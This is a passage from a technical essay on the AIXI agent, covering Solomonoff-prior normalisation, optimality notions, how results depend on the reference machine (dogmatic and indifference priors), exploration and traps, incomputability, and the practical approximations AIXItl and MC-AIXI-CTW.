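It is still unsettled which reading is right. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. One reason to agree is that a program's length determines how much weight an ending receives, and short programs stop at moments that are easy to describe, which need not be dangerous. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, which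 gives anyone who accepts them a reason to adopt the rule. Wyeth calls the new results one line of evidence that pessimism is natural, and doubts that it will be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### Normalisation

Solomonoff himself defended normalisation. For an agent, it divides the probability of each percept by the sum for all percepts:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\xi(e\mid h\,a)}{\sum_{e'}\xi(e'\mid h\,a)}.$$

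Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, say that most researchers have kept the unnormalised prior for technical convenience and that the difference seldom matters, but they found a case in which it does. In this case, every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable rule. The normalised prior learns to predict the repeated bits on every such sequence. On some of them, the unnormalised prior's probability for the correct bit does not converge to one, even though its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. The missing probability is assigned to neither bit. Nothing about these sequences suggests that they are about to end, which favours the view that the missing probability is a defect in the predictions.

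A second case concerns the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A program that stops producing output never outputs a non-black raven, so it counts in favour of the hypothesis until the next observation rules the program out. Leike and Hutter prove that, on any computable sequence that fits the hypothesis, belief in the hypothesis therefore falls infinitely often under the unnormalised prior, although it approaches certainty in the long run. Under the normalised prior, it falls only finitely often.

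There is more than one way to normalise. Suppose three programs have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The heaviest outputs one 0 and stops, another outputs 0s forever, and the last outputs 1s forever. Solomonoff's method uses every program for as long as it makes predictions, so it gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 3/4. Leike and Hutter also consider removing all programs that ever stop. The probability of a 0 is then 1/2, but the resulting mixture is even harder to compute.

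Normalisation also makes an agent ignore the risk that an action will stop its percepts. Suppose programs with 99% of the weight stop if the agent jumps off the cliff, and the rest give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the jump. Staying put gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle. AIXI values the jump at about 0.01 per cycle, so it stays. An agent that uses normalised probabilities values the jump at 1 per cycle, so it jumps.

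## What is proved about the agent, and how far it depends on the reference machine

AIXI is optimal by its own estimates, since by definition no policy has a higher expected total reward under its mixture ξ. In 2003 Hutter also wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could solve problems or learn tasks in significantly fewer cycles. He had no proof, and he admitted that it was hard even to say what to prove.

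### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Because every environment has a positive weight in ξ, such a policy would have a higher weighted average of values than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest average possible.

Pareto optimality doesn't exclude a rival that gains a lot in many environments and loses a little in a few. Hutter therefore also considered balanced Pareto optimality, which is judged by adding up the gains and losses, each multiplied by the weight of its environment. AIXI has this property too, for the same reason.

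In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighted average to measure intelligence. They condensed many existing definitions into one, according to which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi .$$

The value of π in the environment ν lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if π receives the highest possible reward in every cycle. The sum is the value of π under the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest score of all policies if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

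No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one environment in the sum gives a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, and another always gives 0. The lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that minimises its expected reward. Leike and Hutter point out that a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table, because discounting gives the later cycles almost no weight. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent can learn.

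Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure extremely general, but note that a practical test has to approximate it because it is computable only in the limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. That objection concerns the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which depend on the reference machine.

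### A first action that decides everything

An example of Hutter's shows why nobody can prove that an agent does nearly as well as AIμ in every environment. It has two worlds and two actions, 0 and 1. In the first world, taking action 0 in cycle 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and taking action 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the second world, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent's later actions don't affect its rewards in either world.

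Over 100 cycles, AIμ collects a reward of 100 in either world because it is given the true environment. An agent without that information must choose before it has any evidence, and each action earns nothing in one of the two worlds. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected reward is 50 in both. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Over m cycles, every agent has an expected regret of at least m/2 in at least one of these worlds.

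The difficulty arises even when no mistake is irreversible. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of about a million always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Specifying the correct action takes about 20 bits, but the agent can find it only by trying actions one after another. In the worst case it makes about a million errors, compared with about 20 in sequence prediction. Hutter concludes that no useful error bound for agents can depend on the environment's complexity alone, and that this is not a flaw in AIXI, because the same limit applies to every agent that doesn't know μ.

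Hutter therefore suggested a more lenient standard, which compares AIXI's next action with the one AIμ would take after the same history. By this standard, the agent in the heaven-and-hell example makes one wrong decision instead of losing m rewards. He thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly, and claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would shrink to zero in every problem "of relevance". That claim turned out to be too optimistic, unless "relevance" excludes the counterexamples.

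### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter also use heaven and hell environments to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always takes the same action. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then some other policy π′ would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must therefore choose different actions after some history h that both can produce. Let α be the action that π takes there. We can define an environment that outputs the percepts in h and then makes every later reward 1 if the next action is α, and 0 otherwise. π does better than π′ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that π′ does at least as well in every environment.

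The environment is computable even if π is not, because the environment's program only has to contain one finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that choose at random. It also shows that a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states is enough for the construction, so restricting the class to such processes would not make the criterion useful. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

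### Exchanging two codes on the toy machine

Balanced Pareto optimality and the intelligence score do distinguish between policies, but they use the reference machine's weights. In the toy machine, a small change is enough to alter how they rank policies. Suppose P2 and P3 swap codes, so that P3 gets 10 and P2 gets 110. All four programs behave as before, and the agent again starts by taking s and receiving 1/2.

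This reward eliminates P3. The remaining weights are 1/2 for P1, 1/8 for P2 and 1/8 for P4, which gives posterior probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With three cycles left, the values are

$$Q(s)=\tfrac56\left(\tfrac12+1\right)=\tfrac54,\qquad Q(t)=\tfrac16(1+2)+\tfrac56\left(0+\tfrac45\right)=\tfrac76 .$$

| Code of P2 | Value of s | Value of t | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9/7 | 10/7 | t |
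| 110 | 5/4 | 7/6 | s |

Adding one bit to the code of P2 reverses the agent's choice. In the last three cycles, the agent with the original coding collects 3 if P2 is the true program and 1 if P1 is. The agent with the new coding collects 3/2 in either case. Each agent is better by the standard of its own machine, so an intelligence test based on either coding would rank the agent with that coding first.

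This bias is mild. P1 is now four times as probable as P2, so trying t is the better choice when five or more cycles are left. Leike and Hutter looked for reference machines whose effect does not disappear so easily.

### The indifference prior

On the first of these machines, every policy is equally good. Suppose the agent lives for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary reference machine U, Leike and Hutter define a new machine U′ on which every program begins with m extra bits $s_1$ to $s_m$:

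$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t}) := U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

The xor operation flips the action in cycle k if $s_k$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if $s_k$ is 0. The program p then receives the resulting actions.

Suppose the agent lives for one cycle, and a program p gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0. On U′, p has two versions, 0p, which rewards action 1, and 1p, which rewards action 0. They have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the expected reward is 1/2 for either action. In a longer life, the agent may work out from its percepts which of its past actions were flipped, but this gives it no information about the bits for later cycles. Its percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever it does, and all its choices are ties. If it breaks ties alphabetically, as Hutter suggested, it takes the same action for its whole life.

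U′ is universal because, given m zeros followed by a program, it behaves exactly as U does on that program. But it is strange in having no programs of m bits or fewer. The theorem also no longer applies if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction has neither of these weaknesses. It can keep AIXI on almost any course of action, by making the agent afraid of every alternative. Leike and Hutter start with a computable policy π, the "dogma", and an environment ν. As long as the agent obeys π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture ξ. From the agent's first deviation on, every reward is 0. The new mixture is

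$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is again a universal mixture. It gives every environment in Hutter's class a positive weight, because ξ does, and ν itself belongs to the class, because π is computable.

The theorem states that the agent obeys π after any history in which it has obeyed so far and in which ξ gives π a value above ε. The proof begins with what the agent can learn. While it obeys, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no percept changes the odds between them. The posterior probability of ν therefore stays at

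$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and that of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Next, compare the two options. If the agent goes on obeying, ν and ξ agree about what follows, so obedience is worth at least the value that ξ gives to π, which is more than ε. If the agent deviates, it receives nothing under ν and at most the maximum value of 1 under ξ. Deviating is thus worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1<\varepsilon .$$

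Following π is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to hell if it deviates. Suppose π presses a left button that gives a reward of 0.02 in every cycle, while a right button would give 1. Once the agent has learned the left button's reward, it keeps pressing that button. It would deviate only if it expected less than about 0.01 from following π, because it would then lose little by ending up in hell.

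The agent in the earlier two-button example had a simpler form of the same fear, but it could have learned the truth by watching someone else press the button. Here, seeing someone else disobey unharmed would not help, because the environment ν gives that observation the same probability as ξ does and punishes only the agent's own disobedience.

A small enough ε makes the agent follow the policy for as many cycles as one likes, and discounting makes the rewards after that negligible. So for any computable policy and any margin of error, there is a reference machine on which, in every environment, AIXI earns within that margin of what the policy earns. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the match can be exact, and the policy doesn't have to be computable. In that case, no history has an action that is right on every reference machine. *Realism about the external world* proposes counting a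 result as a prediction of a theory based on Solomonoff's prior only if it holds for every universal machine. By that rule, AIXI with a finite lifetime would not recommend any action.

The same construction makes AIXI fail at tasks that look easy. Suppose the agent has to guess the bits of a sequence of all 0s and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that repeats the guesses 0, 1, 1 is right every third time. If this policy is the dogma, AIXI sticks to it and averages a reward of 1/3 per guess, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. AIXI can also get stuck in any loop of a Markov decision process that gives some reward, or on any machine in a row of slot machines that does.

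Agents that count only the present cycle's reward are an exception, because Hutter's error bound guarantees that they learn to predict sequences. The dogma can't keep such an agent obeying the policy for long. When the policy guesses wrongly, obeying it earns no reward in that cycle, so once the agent can predict the wrong guess, the threat of receiving nothing no longer deters it from disobeying.

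### Intelligence relative to a machine

The score Υ and AIXI each depend on a reference machine, and if the two machines differ, AIXI may score very badly. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior. Whichever reference machine is used to define Υ, some computable policy scores almost as low as possible, and some reference machine for AIXI makes it behave like that policy.

One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a test on which it scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is α. Let ν be an environment in which α leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and score all agents with the mixture 0.999 ν + 0.001 ξ. Every deterministic policy that starts with α, including AIXI, then scores at most 0.001, and every one that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the first action.

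The third result is that every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some version of the measure.

These proofs show that such machines exist, but not that anyone would choose one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the proofs don't contradict the guarantees for prediction, because those bounds are finite for each sequence but can be arbitrarily large. The results do refute the idea that the score measures intelligence independently of the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI "a relative theory", a description they also apply to its account of intelligence.

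### The search for natural machines

An obvious objection is that nobody would use these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, and suggest that their results could guide the search for natural ones. But it is hard to say in general what makes a machine unnatural.

One of Hutter's suggestions was to require a short compiler between the chosen machine and a reference machine U. This should prevent a designer from giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits for the lengths involved, in bits:

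| Machine | Compiler that runs it on U | Compiler that runs U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and O(1) is a constant. For an agent that lives for 2³² cycles, the indifference prior needs a compiler of about four billion bits, so a limit on compiler length would exclude the machine described above. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, however, the compiler in the last column needs only about 7 bits. The length of the other compiler depends mainly on K(π), which is small for a policy as simple as "always press left". A limit on compiler length would therefore still admit machines that tie the agent to a single button. It also requires a reference machine U from which to measure, so it does not settle which machine to choose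 in the first place.

In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by comparing all universal machines with one another. When a universal machine is fed random bits, they sometimes happen to form a compiler, and the machine starts to behave like another one. Short compilers come up more often, so the machine is more likely to switch to one that is easy to simulate. If this process had a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities that further transitions leave unchanged, one could weight the machines by it instead of picking one. Müller found that no such distribution exists.

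A stricter definition of universality doesn't solve the problem either. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes Solomonoff's definition, the one used so far, from a looser one, which requires only that each program for another machine have a counterpart at most a fixed number of bits longer. The machine behind the indifference prior satisfies even Solomonoff's stricter definition, because m zeros followed by U's own compiler for another machine form a compiler for that machine.

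*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes that, in any solution, the class of natural machines must not allow a designer to assign weights at will. This condition rules out the dogmatic prior but does not identify a machine.

### Why a better machine would not be enough

Even a natural machine would leave AIXI with a weakness that every universal prior shares. Researchers call a policy π asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of the class,

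$$V_\mu^*(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to 0$$

as the history h grows. The first term is the value of the best policy from h on, and the second is the value of π. As in Hutter's lenient standard, the comparison starts from the agent's own history, so it forgives a bad first action that nothing can repair.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that uses an environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second starts a detour without rewards, which lasts longer the later the agent starts it. Eventually, a detour takes up nearly all of the future that matters to the agent's discounted total reward.

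Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. At the start of each late detour, the true value of its policy would be close to zero, and on-policy convergence would bring the agent's estimate close to zero too. But the agent never gives this environment less than its prior weight w, and it could always earn 1/2 there by avoiding detours, so it must estimate that its best plan is worth at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI eventually stops taking the detour and always takes the first action.

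A second environment can be identical to the first until AIXI stops exploring, but have the second action lead to rewards of 1 afterwards. AIXI never tries that action again, so it earns half of what it could from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The reference machine influences when AIXI stops exploring, but on every machine it stops too early for some environment.

### Adding exploration

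The problem arises because an agent with discounted rewards has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and depends on its prior. Designers can make it explore more than its own calculation would lead it to, but occasional single trials are not enough. A better reward may take many steps to reach, and it may become available only after the agent has last checked. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever, and some of its explorations have to last for a whole effective horizon.

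Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) behaves like AIXI until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for an entire effective horizon. The threshold falls over time. Lattimore proved that the gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value, averaged over all cycles so far, shrinks to zero in every environment of the class.

The proof requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows as fast as age, each exploration takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the average can't converge. Lattimore showed that no deterministic policy can have this property in that case. This excludes the quadratic discount and the universal discount, which Hutter prefers.

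Thompson sampling is simpler and doesn't need this condition. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. In the deterministic case, if the agent draws an environment that overestimates the reward from its policy, the agent receives less than predicted and rules that environment out. An environment that underestimates the available reward may remain possible while the agent follows its policy, but eventually the agent draws an environment with a better policy, and the higher rewards rule out the first one. The general proof uses a different method, because in a random environment a low reward may just be bad luck.

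In the earlier two-button example, the agent with machine V considered a trap four times as probable as a generous button, so AIXI never pressed the right button. An agent using Thompson sampling draws the generous program with probability 1/5 each time, so it has an 89% chance of pressing the button within ten draws. After the press, the agent's reward doubles from then on if the button is generous, but the agent loses everything if it is a trap.

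Thompson sampling can be wasteful even where there is no danger. Suppose a slot machine has 101 arms. The first always pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 cycles, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first arm and loses 0.1 compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Its guarantee covers only long-run performance, which those 50 cycles don't affect.

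If an agent can always recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality does bring a benefit over finite lifetimes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if the loss from behaving badly until cycle t, and only then switching to the best policy, goes to zero as t grows. In such an environment, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so the average loss per cycle goes to zero. This too requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. A growing horizon also helps, because a longer future leaves more time to make up for a mistake. With geometric discounting the horizon is constant, and the recoverability condition then excludes many environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was.

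The converse does not hold, because an agent can perform extremely well without being asymptotically optimal in the sense defined above. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 1 and the other pays 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses a total reward of just 20 in the first million cycles, but its policy isn't asymptotically optimal because the gap at those cycles never shrinks.

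For an agent that can break things in the real world, asymptotic optimality may be worse than AIXI's caution. Once an agent is in an inescapable trap, every action is equally bad and hence optimal, so the criterion does not penalize falling into traps. It even requires the agent to enter them, since any of them might hide a large reward. The thesis quotes Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike and Hutter make the same complaint about BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

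### The results that survive, and how AIXI stands today

The guarantees for prediction hold on every reference machine. On-policy convergence does too, so AIXI learns the value of its own policy even under a dogmatic prior. The remaining optimality results either depend on the agent's own prior, like Bayes-optimality and the intelligence score, or apply to every policy, like Pareto optimality.

Hutter proved a stronger theorem for smaller classes of environments. If some sequence of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value in every environment of a class, whatever the agent did before, then so does an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of only that class. Ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states meet this condition if the horizon grows without limit. An agent in such a process can always get back to every state, so exploring the whole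 process takes a limited number of steps, which take up a shrinking share of the horizon.

This result does not carry over to AIXI, because AIXI's mixture also contains every other computable environment, including those that punish disobedience forever. To use the result, the designer would have to know beforehand that the environment is of the kind it covers. An agent that explores systematically at first and later switches to AIXI's policy can make the gap to the best policy as small as one likes, provided it explores for long enough. But it can't tell when it has explored enough, because it doesn't know the true environment.

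Hutter had also mentioned that one could do without such theorems by regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians commonly treat a slot machine with unknown odds by assuming that all odds are equally likely and maximising the expected reward, and many consider the result optimal without further proof. AIXI does the same with all computable environments and a prior based on simplicity. This defence is consistent, but it is only as convincing as the prior, and the dogmatic prior is also based on simplicity if one measures simplicity on a suitably chosen reference machine.

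*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a recent paper co-written by Hutter, still calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent because its hypotheses are arguably the most general available. The paper concedes that AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal, contrary to an earlier conjecture. It attributes this failure to bad choices of the prior, with the dogmatic prior as its main example, and recommends additional exploration such as Thompson sampling. That diagnosis is too narrow, because Orseau's proof works for every universal prior. The additional exploration also brings back the problem of traps.

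Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They also call AIXI the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which is correct if the agent and the score share a reference machine. Their overview does not discuss the dogmatic prior, but it raises a related objection, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Using a smaller class of hypotheses would require strong assumptions about our world. A less drastic option is to choose a different reference machine, and in practice they suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Data can correct a bias that leads to wrong predictions, but a dogmatic prior leads to no such errors as long as the agent obeys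 it.

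## Why the agent cannot be computed, and what can be run instead

AIXI's predictions depend on a sum over infinitely many programs, and a computer can approximate that sum only from below. It can't calculate how much weight remains to be added, because it can't determine which of the programs that haven't yet produced output will eventually do so.

To predict a percept, the computer has to divide one such sum by another. Its estimates of both sums rise during the calculation, so the quotient can go up or down. Suppose it has found programs with a total weight of 0.02 that fit the history, and those that predict a reward after action s have a weight of 0.015. Its estimate of the reward's probability is 0.75. If it then finds programs with another 0.02 of weight that fit the history but predict no reward, the estimate drops to 0.375. The estimates eventually settle, but the computer cannot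 determine when they have.

Comparing two actions is harder still. If action s is worth 0.6 and action t is worth 0.5, accurate enough estimates will show that s is better. If both are worth exactly 0.5, no estimate can prove the tie, because the values could still differ by less than the estimate's error. Even AIμ, which knows its environment, has this problem.

### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter prove that, for any reference machine, no program can compute AIXI's actions, even one that avoids computing the sum. Suppose such a program existed. Another program could then use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.

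AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so its reward is always 0. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its policy's value approaches 0. But this environment predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior probability never falls below its prior weight w, and AIXI always estimates that deviating is worth at least w. Once its estimate for its own policy falls below w, AIXI would have to deviate, which contradicts the fact that it never does.

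Leike and Hutter measure how far AIXI is from computable with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels. Level 1 contains what an ordinary program can compute. Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems, for which a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, though nobody can tell when that has happened. A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines which ordinary programs halt, could solve these problems outright. Level 3 requires an oracle for machines that already have a halting oracle, and level 4 requires an oracle for machines that have the level 3 oracle.

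The table gives the levels sufficient for each agent. An ε-optimal agent may choose any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

| Agent | Horizon | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a computable environment that never ends | finite or infinite | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, step-by-step calculation | finite or infinite | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, one-line formula | finite | 3 | 2 |
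| AIXI, one-line formula | infinite, with discounting | 4 | 3 |

The last two columns differ because of the need to break ties. Giving up exact optimality sacrifices little, since ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

The infinite horizon adds a level only for the one-line formula, which excludes rewards from histories that break off. Looking further ahead reveals that some programs stop, so the computer has to remove rewards it had already counted. The step-by-step calculation keeps those rewards, so if rewards are never negative, its total can only rise as the horizon grows.

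Leike and Hutter also construct special reference machines to show that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. On one machine, most of the prior weight goes to an environment whose observations can specify any program. The agent has two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle. The second gives 1 if the specified program halts, but if the program never halts, the agent receives no more percepts. An agent whose value is within 1/9 of the best must press the second button exactly when the program halts, so it solves the halting problem.

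A similar construction shows that even an ε-optimal agent is beyond level 2 if it uses the one-line formula with an infinite horizon. The paper bases its statement that AIXI is not limit computable on this result. It proves less about the exact agent that uses the step-by-step calculation, and in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter wrote only that AIXI "may be as hard as" level 3.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that incomputability seems to undermine Solomonoff's method as a foundation for artificial intelligence, since nobody can build a system that uses it. The method's defenders reply that algorithms can approximate it, and that it can still serve as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard". Leike and Hutter accept ideals only up to level 2, because an ideal beyond that could not guide practical work. The ε-optimal agent with the step-by-step calculation is within this limit. *Nonparametric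 General Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit-computable agent whose average gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

However, limit computability is a weak form of approximation. A program that approximates AIXI may give bad answers for a trillion years before it gives a good one. No general method can bound the error in its current answer, so an agent that has to act by a deadline needs a different design.

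### AIXItl: obeying the program with the best proven claim

Hutter first considered restricting the mixture to environments of at most l bits that respond within t steps. This makes the agent computable, but it must still search every possible future. In chess, it would outperform any brute-force player that searches for time t, but such players are very weak.

His second design, AIXItl, uses programs as policies. In each cycle, a program proposes an action and rates itself by stating how much future reward it expects to collect under the universal mixture ξ. Since a bad program could claim an enormous reward, AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

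1. Write down every string of $l_P$ bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

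Although ξ is incomputable, it is still possible to prove a lower bound on a program's value under ξ, and a lower bound is enough. A program can run candidate environments for a limited time, add up the weighted rewards it would collect in those that fit the history, and report the sum as its rating. Any environments it has missed can only add to the true value, so the rating never exceeds that value. Hutter leaves out the division that normalises the weights, because with it a partial sum would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound. Given more time, such programs can bring their ratings arbitrarily close to the value of AIXI's policy.

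Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate of its own reward is always at least as high as the self-estimate of any program that is at most l bits long, runs for at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. The proof search runs once and takes time proportional to $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$. Each cycle after that takes time proportional to $2^l\cdot t$.

These running times rule out any practical use. With l = 100, which is about 12 characters of text, and t = 1,000,000, a cycle takes about $10^{36}$ steps. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years. Proofs are typically much longer than the programs they describe, and checking every 1,000-bit string as a possible proof would take about $10^{307}$ steps.

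The theorem also compares programs by the ratings they give themselves rather than by their results. A program that plays chess very well but cannot justify its moves has to rate itself at 0, so AIXItl ignores it. Hutter doubts that a program could make good decisions without any justification for them, but concedes that it may be unable to turn its justification into a provable estimate within reasonable time. Other programs never overrate themselves but have no short proof of this. Switching between programs can also cause trouble, since one program may have to continue a chess game from a position that only the previous program can handle.

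Hutter uses encryption to show how far AIXItl falls short of AIXI. RSA, a common encryption method, protects messages with a public number that is the product of two large primes. AIXI can decrypt these messages after very little experience, because a short program can find the primes by trying every possibility, and AIXI puts no limit on how long programs run. AIXItl could not find the primes with any practical set-up time.

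AIXItl never computes ξ, but it still uses the universal machine. The machine runs the candidate policies, and the weights of its programs define the value that no rating may exceed.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: context trees and sampled futures

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent derived from AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, and published it in final form in 2011. It replaces the programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might predict that the next bit is probably 1 if the last bit was 0, but also use the bit before that if the last bit was 1. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to one context, meaning a particular sequence of recent bits, and estimates the probability of a 1 from how often a 1 has followed that context.

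The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, and gives a tree M the weight

$$2^{-\Gamma(M)},$$

where Γ(M) is the number of nodes in M, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and the number roughly squares with each further level, so the agent could never go through them one by one. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, calculates the average without listing the trees. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the rule for the agent's version. At each node n above the maximum depth,

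$$P^n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{leaf}}^n+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}.$$

The first term treats the node as a leaf, and the second splits it on one more bit of context. The computation for each new bit grows only linearly with D.

With D = 1 there are two trees, each with weight 1/2. One ignores the context, and the other uses the previous bit to predict the next. Suppose eight bits strictly alternate between 0 and 1. The first tree's counts are four 0s and four 1s, which don't help predict the next bit. The second tree keeps separate counts for each value of the previous bit, so its counts record that each bit is always followed by its opposite. With the agent's estimator, the odds after these eight bits are 70 to 1 in favour of the second tree.

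The agent plans by random sampling instead of a full expectimax search. It uses its model to simulate several hundred possible futures, simulating more of them for actions that have done well so far, and estimates an action's value from the average reward. It looks only a few cycles ahead, so its estimates seldom include the long-term benefit of an experiment. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions during training, often at first and less often later.

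They tested the agent on small games whose rules it had to learn from its percepts. The table shows how much training and search it needed to play nearly optimally, and the average reward per cycle it achieved.

| Game | Cycles of training | Search time per cycle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
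| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, one of two doors hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, which reveals the right door 85% of the time. In the extended version, it can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before opening a door. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, no strategy can average more than 1/18 (about 0.056) against the opponent in the test. The agent reached this optimum but needed five million cycles.

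The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison. But the games were a weak test of its planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much simpler method that tries each action and then continues at random, the results were about the same in six of the eight games. The clear exception was the extended tiger game, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

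The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its trees used at most the last 96 bits of history, and each cycle of this game takes 26 bits, so its predictions depended on fewer than four cycles.

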